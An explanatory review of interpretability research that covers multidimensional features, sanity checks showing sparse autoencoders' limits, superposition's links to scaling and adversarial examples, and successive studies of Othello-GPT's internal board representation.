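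Engels and colleagues proposed a revised superposition hypothesis, in which an activation is still a sum of many sparse features, but a feature can have more than one dimension. Each feature occupies a small subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. They could not explain why they had found so few interpretable multidimensional features. Goodfire has since clustered dictionary entries from Llama 3.1 8B and reports more, including a temperature scale running from an entry for cold weather to one for extreme heat.

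Engels and colleagues had described circular representations as the fundamental unit of computation for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Two studies from 2026 narrow this claim. One of them, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues), found that Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of months.

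In causal tests, copying part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from months questions into addition problems produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The sum forms at layer 18, but a circle for the answer month appears reliably only from about layer 22. The circle of months therefore represents the question and later the answer, while the addition happens elsewhere. The addition involves other circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so it still depends on features with more than one dimension.

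Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether the gaps between neighbouring days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shift was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

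The model then had to predict the hour of a train on a given day. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size outside the plane of the circle shifted it by one to two hours. When a sentence was undecided between two days, activations moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's radius, not into the gap between the two days. Steering around the circle at an early layer also changed the model's predictions in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between.

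Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern arises partly because each of the seven days has its own output token. A truly continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. Their result also makes it less certain that the weekday circle is a single feature. It could instead be seven one-dimensional features, each a line from a shared centre with confidence as the distance along it, similar to the five features that shared a plane as a pentagon in the toy model. The calendar order would then need a separate explanation, such as how often the days appear together in text.

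### Dictionaries trained on random networks

If an SAE score measures what a network has learned, it should be lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on copies with randomised weights and on the models before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

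As is usual in this kind of scoring, a language model described 100 entries from each dictionary, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked words really activated the entries. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In small models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose scores had separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

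In trained models, dictionary entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract features, whereas those from randomised models mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens. Descriptions such as "fires on the word 'serendipitous'" are easy to get right, so a dictionary of simple word detectors can score well.

Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have the structure that SAEs are designed to find, because any particular word is rare, and that a random network may preserve it. On that view, the SAE describes the random network correctly, and the mistake is to treat a high score as evidence of learned computation.

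Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. One baseline fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, another let them move only slightly from random starting points, and a third fixed the weights that determine when each entry fires. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, these baselines came close to ordinary SAEs:

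| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting named concepts with few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline with slightly movable directions is less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a good deal. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. At that limit, it can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Even so, the results show that finding better directions hardly improves an SAE's scores on these measures.

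The same group also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 entries, one for each feature. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Earlier tests in which SAEs succeeded on artificial data typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, while this one had 32 times as many.

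### Dictionaries that disagree about the units

Bricken and colleagues had noticed that one dictionary entry can split into several in a larger dictionary. An entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three, including one for letters and one for digits. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that dictionaries of different sizes differ in more than their level of detail.

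"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" (2025) compared dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders had learned from the same layer of GPT-2 small, by moving entries between them. If adding an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, the smaller one had lacked information that the entry captured. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657, including one for "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary with 768 entries. Other entries in larger dictionaries combined several entries from smaller ones.

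The sparsity penalty can cause a dictionary to learn combinations of features instead of the individual features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, describes a blue square with two active entries, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one active entry, so training may produce this dictionary even if the network itself keeps colour and shape separate.

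Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to look for entries that combined simpler features. The second SAE split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. When given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, but left open whether such a list exists.

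In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a less visible problem that they called feature absorption. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, one entry seemed to detect words that start with S but did not fire on "short". A separate entry for "short" fired instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. Removing that entry's contribution greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but it had no significant effect when the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of the entry.

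The penalty on total activation leads the SAE to leave a general entry inactive on a word it should cover. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular features of strength 1. If each has its own entry, the word "short" activates both, and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower the penalty without reconstructing the activation any worse by using this combined entry for "short" and leaving the "starts with S" entry inactive.

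Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, where there is no superposition. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such problems depend on how often features occur together, whether or not they are correlated, and that small dictionaries can split features too.

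### Scaling laws and adversarial examples

Other researchers tested superposition through its consequences, which does not require a list of features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, applied it to scaling laws, the regular way in which a language model's loss falls as the model grows. If a model represents only its most common features and drops the rest, its loss should depend on how common the dropped ones are. If it represents all of them with overlapping directions, the loss should come mainly from interference. The average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, which gives:

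loss from interference ∝ 1/m

Doubling the width should then halve this part of the loss, almost regardless of how common the features are. Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models fit this prediction and show strong superposition. The argument explains why different data might produce similar scaling laws. The fit is still indirect evidence, because a different mechanism could also make the loss fall in inverse proportion to width.

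Elhage and colleagues had already linked superposition to adversarial examples in their toy networks. An attacker can raise a feature's apparent strength by slightly changing many features that overlap with it. If 50 features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target. These features need not have anything else in common, which might explain why such changes often look like noise.

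Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples in toy models and in ResNet18, an image classifier, and concluded that superposition is "at least one causal factor". *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson et al., 2025) also attributes vulnerability to adversarial attacks to interference between features. The ResNet18 experiments matter most here because nobody built superposition into that network. They support the claim that features interfere with each other in a real network, but they do not establish how many features the network has.

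### Three claims with different fates

The claim that networks store more features than they have dimensions remains plausible, and none of the revisions contradicts it, but the case for it now rests less on polysemantic neurons and more on scaling laws and adversarial examples. No one has yet directly counted the features a layer uses, and the number also depends on how later layers read them. Shi and colleagues describe two rare features that share one dimension. A decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while a purely linear one leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

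The claim that features are single directions was too broad. It fits many features, including those for board squares in the Othello network, but not the number circles that Llama uses for addition, and probably not the curve manifold in InceptionV1. The weekday circle is now a less certain counterexample. The weaker claim that activations are sums of features in small subspaces, some of them one-dimensional, still stands.

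SAEs do not reliably recover a network's features, though they find some, especially common ones, and can be useful for generating hypotheses. They can miss most of the features in data constructed to have superposition, distort features where there is no superposition, and score well on networks that have learned nothing. An SAE's success or failure is therefore weak evidence about superposition.

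## The board inside Othello-GPT, 2022 to 2023

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence just memorises correlations between items, or also represents the process that produces the sequence. They trained a transformer on Othello and looked for a representation of the board inside it. They chose a board game because a short program can work out the state of every square after every move, which gave them a known list of facts to look for. Researchers have no such list when they study a language model.

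### A network that sees only moves

Othello has an 8 × 8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre. A player must place a new disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A filled square stays filled, but its disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move several squares away.

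Othello-GPT has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. It has one token for each of the 60 squares on which a player can move. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The data did not specify which squares are neighbours, who plays which colour, or that there is a board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

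To rule out memorisation, the group trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board with probes

For each square, Li and colleagues trained probes to read "black", "white" or "empty" from the activation at the latest move. The linear probes used one weighted sum per answer. The nonlinear probes were small networks with a ReLU layer in the middle. Their error rates were:

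| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained | 26.7% | 27.6% | 28.3% | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Linear, trained | 21.9% | 20.4% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
| Nonlinear, untrained | 25.5% | 25.5% | 26.0% | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| Nonlinear, trained | 11.3% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 52.95% of the time, so about 53% of the squares in the data were occupied. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed its colour at random would be wrong half as often, about 26.5% of the time. The error rates for the untrained network are all close to this figure, as one would expect if random weights preserve the list of moves but do not compute which discs have changed colour. The linear probes on the trained network did only slightly better.

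The nonlinear probes recovered almost the whole board from the trained network but not from the untrained one, so the probes were not computing the board from the list of moves by themselves.

### Changing the board

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6 and the researchers want a black one. They adjusted the activation x in small steps that reduced the probe's error on the new board:

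x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error)

Here α is the step size. They then ran the next layer and repeated the edit, continuing through the last layer. A single edit was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also read from earlier positions in the game, where the old board was still intact. Starting at layer 4 worked best, because the board was not yet reliable in earlier layers and the network had too little computation left in the last ones to act on the change.

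If the edited board allowed three moves, for example, the group compared them with the network's top three predictions. If only two of those predictions were correct, that counted as two errors, one for the missing move and one for the illegal move in its place. Across 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially good evidence because the network could not have learned the right moves from games that reached those boards.

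The group also edited one square at a time and recorded how the probability of a chosen move changed. The squares with the largest effect were almost always those that made the move legal.

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT maintains a representation of the board and uses it to choose moves. Because the linear probes had failed, they added that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

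This second conclusion mattered beyond Othello. If a network could store and use a whole board in a form that no weighted sum can read, the many methods that look for features as directions would miss it. Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the Othello study, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

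### From black and white to mine and yours

In March 2023, Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reported that the model's representation of the board was linear after all. He obtained the main results in about 20 hours, starting from a single game. He changed its 30th move so that the square he labels C0 was no longer a legal next move. He then patched individual neuron activations from the original run into the altered one. Patching neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored about 75% of the lost logit for C0.

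Nanda looked at the positions that activated this neuron most strongly and found that it fired on every other move. With black to play, it fired when D1 was white and E2 was black. With white to play, the colours were reversed. Put more simply, it fired when D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the player's own. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so playing a disc on C0 would trap the one on D1.

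This suggested that the network represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Nanda trained one linear probe on the moves where black was to play and another on the moves where white was to play, and both were almost perfectly accurate. Their directions were nearly opposite, and each probe also worked fairly well on the other player's moves if he reversed its answers. He had left out the first and last five moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier than the original.

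### Why the linear probes failed

A small calculation shows how a linear code can defeat a linear probe. For an occupied square, let owner be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let turn be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If black is +1 and white is −1, then:

colour = owner × turn

| Owner | Turn | Colour | Colour × owner | Colour × turn |
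|---|---|---|---|---|
| player to move (+1) | black (+1) | black (+1) | +1 | +1 |
| player to move (+1) | white (−1) | white (−1) | −1 | +1 |
| opponent (−1) | black (+1) | white (−1) | +1 | −1 |
| opponent (−1) | white (−1) | black (+1) | −1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally likely, colour has zero correlation with owner and with turn, so it also has zero correlation with any weighted sum a × owner + b × turn + c. No choice of a, b and c can even give the right sign in all four cases. The sum would have to be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. But the two values in each of these pairs add up to 2c, so c would have to be both positive and negative.

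A nonlinear probe needs only two ReLU units to recover the colour:

colour = ReLU(owner + turn) + ReLU(−owner − turn) − 1

This gives 2 − 1 = 1 if owner and turn are equal, and 0 − 1 = −1 if they differ. Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probe had learned something like this. In that case, the network would have worked out who owns each disc, which is the hard part, and the probe would have done the final multiplication. The control with an untrained network could not reveal this, because an untrained network has no owner signal to multiply.

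The calculation also explains Nanda's two probes. When black is always to play, turn is fixed at +1 and colour equals owner, and when white is always to play, colour equals −owner. So a linear probe works in both cases, but its direction reverses.

A network that represents owner and turn linearly can also have a separate direction for their product, or XOR, which gives the disc's colour. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that such XOR directions are common in models. If Othello-GPT had a strong direction of this kind, a linear probe for black and white would have succeeded. It seems to have had none, although its linear probes did slightly better than a coin toss on colour, so some linear information about colour was present.

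### Accuracy by layer

Two papers later in 2023 tested the new labels more systematically. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the original network. Wattenberg had thus joined the work that overturned his own prediction. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained new networks. Both papers used a single linear probe for all moves, with the answers "mine", "yours" and "empty". Its accuracy in the 8-layer networks was:

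| Layer | Black or white (Hazineh and colleagues) | Mine or yours (Hazineh and colleagues) | Mine or yours (Nanda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Nanda and colleagues number these positions from 0 to 7, but the first figure must have been measured after the first layer. Before any attention, the activation contains only the latest move, which is not enough to reconstruct 90.9% of the board.

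With the new labels, the linear probes were more accurate than the original nonlinear ones in every layer. Nanda and colleagues' control on an untrained network is hard to interpret because its accuracy of 34% to 37% is below the roughly 47% that a probe would get by always predicting "empty". The earlier controls are better evidence of what random weights preserve.

Hazineh and colleagues cite Nanda's post, which had already described the squares in terms of "my" and "their" colour, so their paper is an independent replication on new networks rather than a separate discovery. It shows that the linear code was not specific to one training run.

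### Control by adding vectors

If the board is linear, editing it should not require gradient descent. Nanda had tried this by reversing the activation's coordinate along one probe direction. It worked on the first few examples, but he had to adjust the strength and sometimes the layer, and he tested only individual cases. Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of benchmark as the original study and added a multiple of the probe's direction d in each layer:

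x′ = x + αd

To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, d is the "mine" direction for that square. To erase a disc, d is the "empty" direction. The average number of errors was:

| Change | No edit | Gradient method | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This strengthens the claim that the network uses its representation of the board. Gradient descent is flexible enough to push activations into unusual states that happen to produce the right moves. Adding one fixed direction per square is much less likely to do this.

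Other parts of the network are consistent with this account. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. After the first attention step, a linear probe can already distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy, because a square is occupied if someone has played there. The network also has linear directions that represent which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting one of these directions reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network appears to use them too. This edit was less reliable than changing the board directly.

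Othello-GPT may not rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from around the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most squares are full, so the network might use simpler rules about which squares are empty and what surrounds them. Edits to the internal board still worked on these positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network uses the board alongside any shortcuts.

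Hazineh and colleagues used a different editing method, which changed one layer at a time, and found that it worked under narrower conditions, mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, apparently because the network had already used the board information by then, although the probes were about as accurate there as in any other layer.

A network with only one layer still played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from it, but editing that represented board did not change the network's moves in the expected way. This shows that a probe can find information that a network does not use. A network with four layers and one head per layer did use the board.

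### What a failed linear probe shows

The measurements of Li and colleagues were correct, and Nanda and colleagues describe their own results as compatible with them. Absolute colour is a nonlinear function of the network's activations, but it was a mistake to infer from this that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. The network stores enough to determine the board along linear directions, but in terms that the researchers had not tested for.

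A linear probe's result depends on both how the network encodes information and which labels the probe is trained to predict. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, stressed that such probes measure only how linearly separable the classes are at a given layer. If a linear probe fails, the information may be absent, it may be encoded nonlinearly, or the network may represent a different property from which the labels can be computed. If a nonlinear probe succeeds, that rules out only the first explanation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed because of its own power rather than the representation's structure.

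Nanda and colleagues use gravity, which weakens with the square of distance, to illustrate how whether a representation counts as linear depends on how the feature is labeled. If a neuron's activation equals the squared distance between two objects, it represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity for computing the force.

This freedom to choose labels could make the linear hypothesis too easy to confirm, since a researcher could perhaps find some property that is linear in almost any code. In Othello, however, the new labels are simple and follow from the rules, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs are mine and which are yours, whatever their colours. The same labels also explain the neuron, the alternating attention heads and the effects of adding vectors. Inventing a property that explained all of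 these would be much harder than inventing one that was only linear.

The result is evidence that this network uses linear representations, but it cannot show that all features are single directions, and researchers have since found counterexamples in language models. Whether the network's representation of the board amounts to a world model is a separate question from how the board is encoded.

Later work has confirmed and refined the linear account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network keeps a second linear copy of the board. The original probe was 99.4% accurate in layer 5. After the researchers removed its directions from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which they treat as chance for three possible answers. They found no second linear copy, though the test would not detect a nonlinear one.

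Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked how the board's directions relate to one another. An ordinary probe learns 192 of them separately, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Their probe instead learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state and a map from the activation to a matrix B. It then scores each combination as:

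score = rᵀBf

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. Edits based on it left almost no errors, and neither did edits based on the ordinary linear probe. However, the researchers tuned the edit strength separately for each test position. Lee and colleagues suggest that the linear directions may be projections of a richer structure that combines squares and states. The saving in weights is modest because the square vectors still have 52 dimensions for 64 squares. In a version with 64 dimensions, the directions implied by the new probe matched those of the ordinary one almost perfectly, so the new probe describes how the linear directions fit together without replacing them.

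## What the Othello result shows after later tests, 2024 to 2026

Many people took the Othello experiments to show that the network has a world model of the game. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses "world model" in a weak sense, to mean any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data, which in Othello is the board. In a stronger sense of the term, the network must also compute the board state roughly according to the rules and rely on that board state in new situations.

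There are two rival accounts of how the network works internally. In one, it has a compact model, with one general rule for flipping discs and another for legal moves, applied across the whole board. In the other, it has many local rules for particular squares and lines, each right most of the time, which together predict the board well.

Othello-GPT can't follow a whole game as people do, by updating the board after each move. Each layer can read only what lower layers produced at earlier moves, so layer 5 at move 31 can't use a board that the network completes in layer 5 at move 30. With eight layers, the network can chain at most eight such updates, but a game can have 60 moves. Even a compact model would therefore have to process many moves in parallel.

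The argument from a readable board to a world model in the demanding sense, and from there to language models, has six steps:

1. A probe can read the board from the network's activations.
2. The network uses that board to choose moves.
3. It works out the board by following the rules of the game.
4. It treats openings that reach the same board alike, and openings that reach different boards differently.
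5. It relies on the board when it learns a new task.
6. Language models represent the world in the same way.

### Boards that a probe can read but not change

Reading the board from a network with a probe is weak evidence by itself, because in some games the board can be read directly from the list of moves. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same eight-layer transformer on standard Othello and on three simpler games. They then flipped one disc in the network's representation after 20 moves and checked whether its predictions changed to match. On this test, a score of +1 means the predictions fit the edited board, and −1 means they still fit the old one. Probe scores run from 0, for always guessing a square's most common state, to 1, for perfect accuracy.

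| Game | Probe on the network | Probe on the list of moves | Effect of a linear edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | 0.792 | +0.82 |
| Play next to your own disc, with flipping | 0.947 | 0.888 | +0.35 |
| Play next to your own disc, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

In the last game, every disc keeps its colour and every game fills the same checkerboard, so the square alone determines the colour. A separate representation of colour would add no information. Brodjian and colleagues explain this with the idea of a causal state, the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full history does. They suggest that the complicated rules of standard Othello leave few such summaries simpler than the board.

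A linear edit can fail because the probe directions miss a board that the network uses. In the third game, legal moves still depend on colour, yet the linear edit failed. The group then trained a small network to turn a board into an activation and overwrote the original activation with the result. When they fitted the small network to a single move number, the edits scored +0.86. The successful edits in standard Othello are therefore more informative than the failures elsewhere.

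The standard network also seems to compute its moves from its internal representation of the board rather than directly from the move history. Edits worked best in the middle layers, and the later layers computed legal moves without attending to earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues had suspected that the network uses shortcuts late in the game, which edits at move 20 would not reveal.

### Local rules in single neurons

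In 2024, four researchers studied how Othello-GPT works out the board from the moves and the legal moves from the board. They concluded that it had probably learned a bag of heuristics. Two of them, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, later co-wrote *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which extends the analysis.

The main example was neuron 421 in layer 1, counting layers from 0. When the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". An earlier neuron suppresses it when B4 is empty. The rule does not depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the result. The neuron does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board.

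The researchers looked for neurons that detect the particular lines of discs that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such lines, counting every combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. A corner, for example, has 18, because one to six opposing discs can be trapped in each of three directions. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75% of the lines almost perfectly.

The 2025 follow-up automated the search with decision trees, which predicted a neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance in each of 913 neurons, out of 2,048 in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they used the neurons' average activations instead.

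They then removed the neurons for one line that makes a given move legal. If those neurons implement a local rule, the move's probability should fall when its legality depends on that line but not when a different line makes it legal. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the targeted line, compared with 0.76% of positions with a different line. The tenfold difference supports local rules, but the effect was incomplete, so the network must have other ways to find the same moves.

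A defender of the compact model can reply that a general rule would look much like a collection of separate detectors when a network runs it in parallel. A single sentence can define all 1,036 lines, but Othello-GPT receives the squares as unrelated tokens and has no built-in way to reuse a check elsewhere on the board. Even a flawless network of this design might therefore need one detector for each line.

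The mistakes are therefore better evidence for heuristics than the number of detectors is, because an exact rule would not mislabel discs and then correct them in later layers. The 2024 group also saw the network's estimates for many squares rise and fall repeatedly through the early layers, but they read those layers with a probe trained on a later one, which may have exaggerated the effect. They could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the local rules.

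The heuristics interpretation is compatible with the finding that the network represents the board, because some local rules write to that representation and others read from it. But the interpretation counts against the stronger claim that the network computes the board state by one exact, general procedure.

### Different openings that reach the same board

A network can make legal moves without representing the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

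Their alternative is a pair of tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that if two states of a finite-state system really differ, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two openings that reach the same board. The distinction test checks whether it finds continuations that are legal on one board but not on another.

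They applied both tests to two networks from Li and colleagues, one trained on random legal games and the other on championship games. A continuation counted as allowed if the network gave every move in it a probability above 1%.

| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
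| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that really distinguish the boards, and recall is the share of all truly distinguishing continuations that the network accepts. The compression score for random games is impressive because the test is strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations for each pair of openings and counted the pair as a failure if there was a single disagreement. A low score would have shown that the network's predictions depend on the route to a position as well as the position itself.

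The same strictness makes the zero for championship games hard to interpret. A network trained on random games should give every legal move the same probability, usually well above 1%, while one trained on strong players' games should give bad but legal moves a low probability. If the second network gives a move 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after another, it fails the test, even if it represents the board perfectly.

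A second experiment avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues let each network play, but sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one. With a 10% chance of replacement at each move, the random-games network completed 97% of games without an illegal move, while the championship network completed only 5%. The two networks had performed similarly on the older tests of next-move legality and probe accuracy.

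The result therefore depends on the training data, but the experiment does not show whether style of play or the number of games matters more. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, count 132,588 championship games and almost 24 million random ones. They trained seven models that had no prior language training. Error rates on the next move were 14% to 21% with 200,000 random games and less than 0.1% with the full random set. Training on about 130,000 random games and repeating Vafa and colleagues' tests would help separate the effect of playing style from that of the number of games.

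Training on random data does not guarantee success either. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on random walks through Manhattan's streets. A probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.50 on compression.

### What the network assumes on a new task

The network could use the board to predict moves without using it to learn other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, and training the network further on 100 examples, then repeating the process with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises from the board, it should give the same answer to any two openings that reach the same board, and its answers for different boards should vary independently. All the openings were reorderings of the same ten moves, so the network could not succeed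 just by detecting which moves had occurred.

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones, where 1 is perfect. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not improved either score. The Othello-trained transformer was also worse at separating boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). Vafa and colleagues concluded that it generalises from the set of legal moves rather than from the board.

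This result is weaker evidence against a stored board than it seems. Even if a network stored all 64 squares perfectly, each along its own direction, two boards that differ by one disc would have very similar activations. After training on only 100 random labels, the network would therefore tend to give both the same answer. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other more than other boards do. Comparing only pairs that differ in the same number of squares would test this explanation. The imperfect score on identical boards is harder to reconcile with a stored board, though it could arise if the activations also carry information about recent moves.

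The same study contains evidence that points the other way. When the new task was a simple property of the board, learning Othello first helped the transformer:

| New task | Random starting weights | Trained on Othello first |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

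None of these properties determines which moves are legal, so the network must have learned something useful about the discs beyond the set of legal moves. It seems to use information about the board for tasks whose answers vary smoothly with the position, but it doesn't seem to treat each board as a separate state.

### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello task with GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven learned to make legal moves, so the ability does not depend on one design. Prior training on language often made them worse at Othello. Asking for two moves in a row raised the error rate on random games from below 0.1% to between 3% and 6%. If the second move were as reliable as the first, the rate would be at most about 0.2%. The increase is hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect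 complete games that Vafa and colleagues observed, so it may be partly due to the way the models produced two moves.

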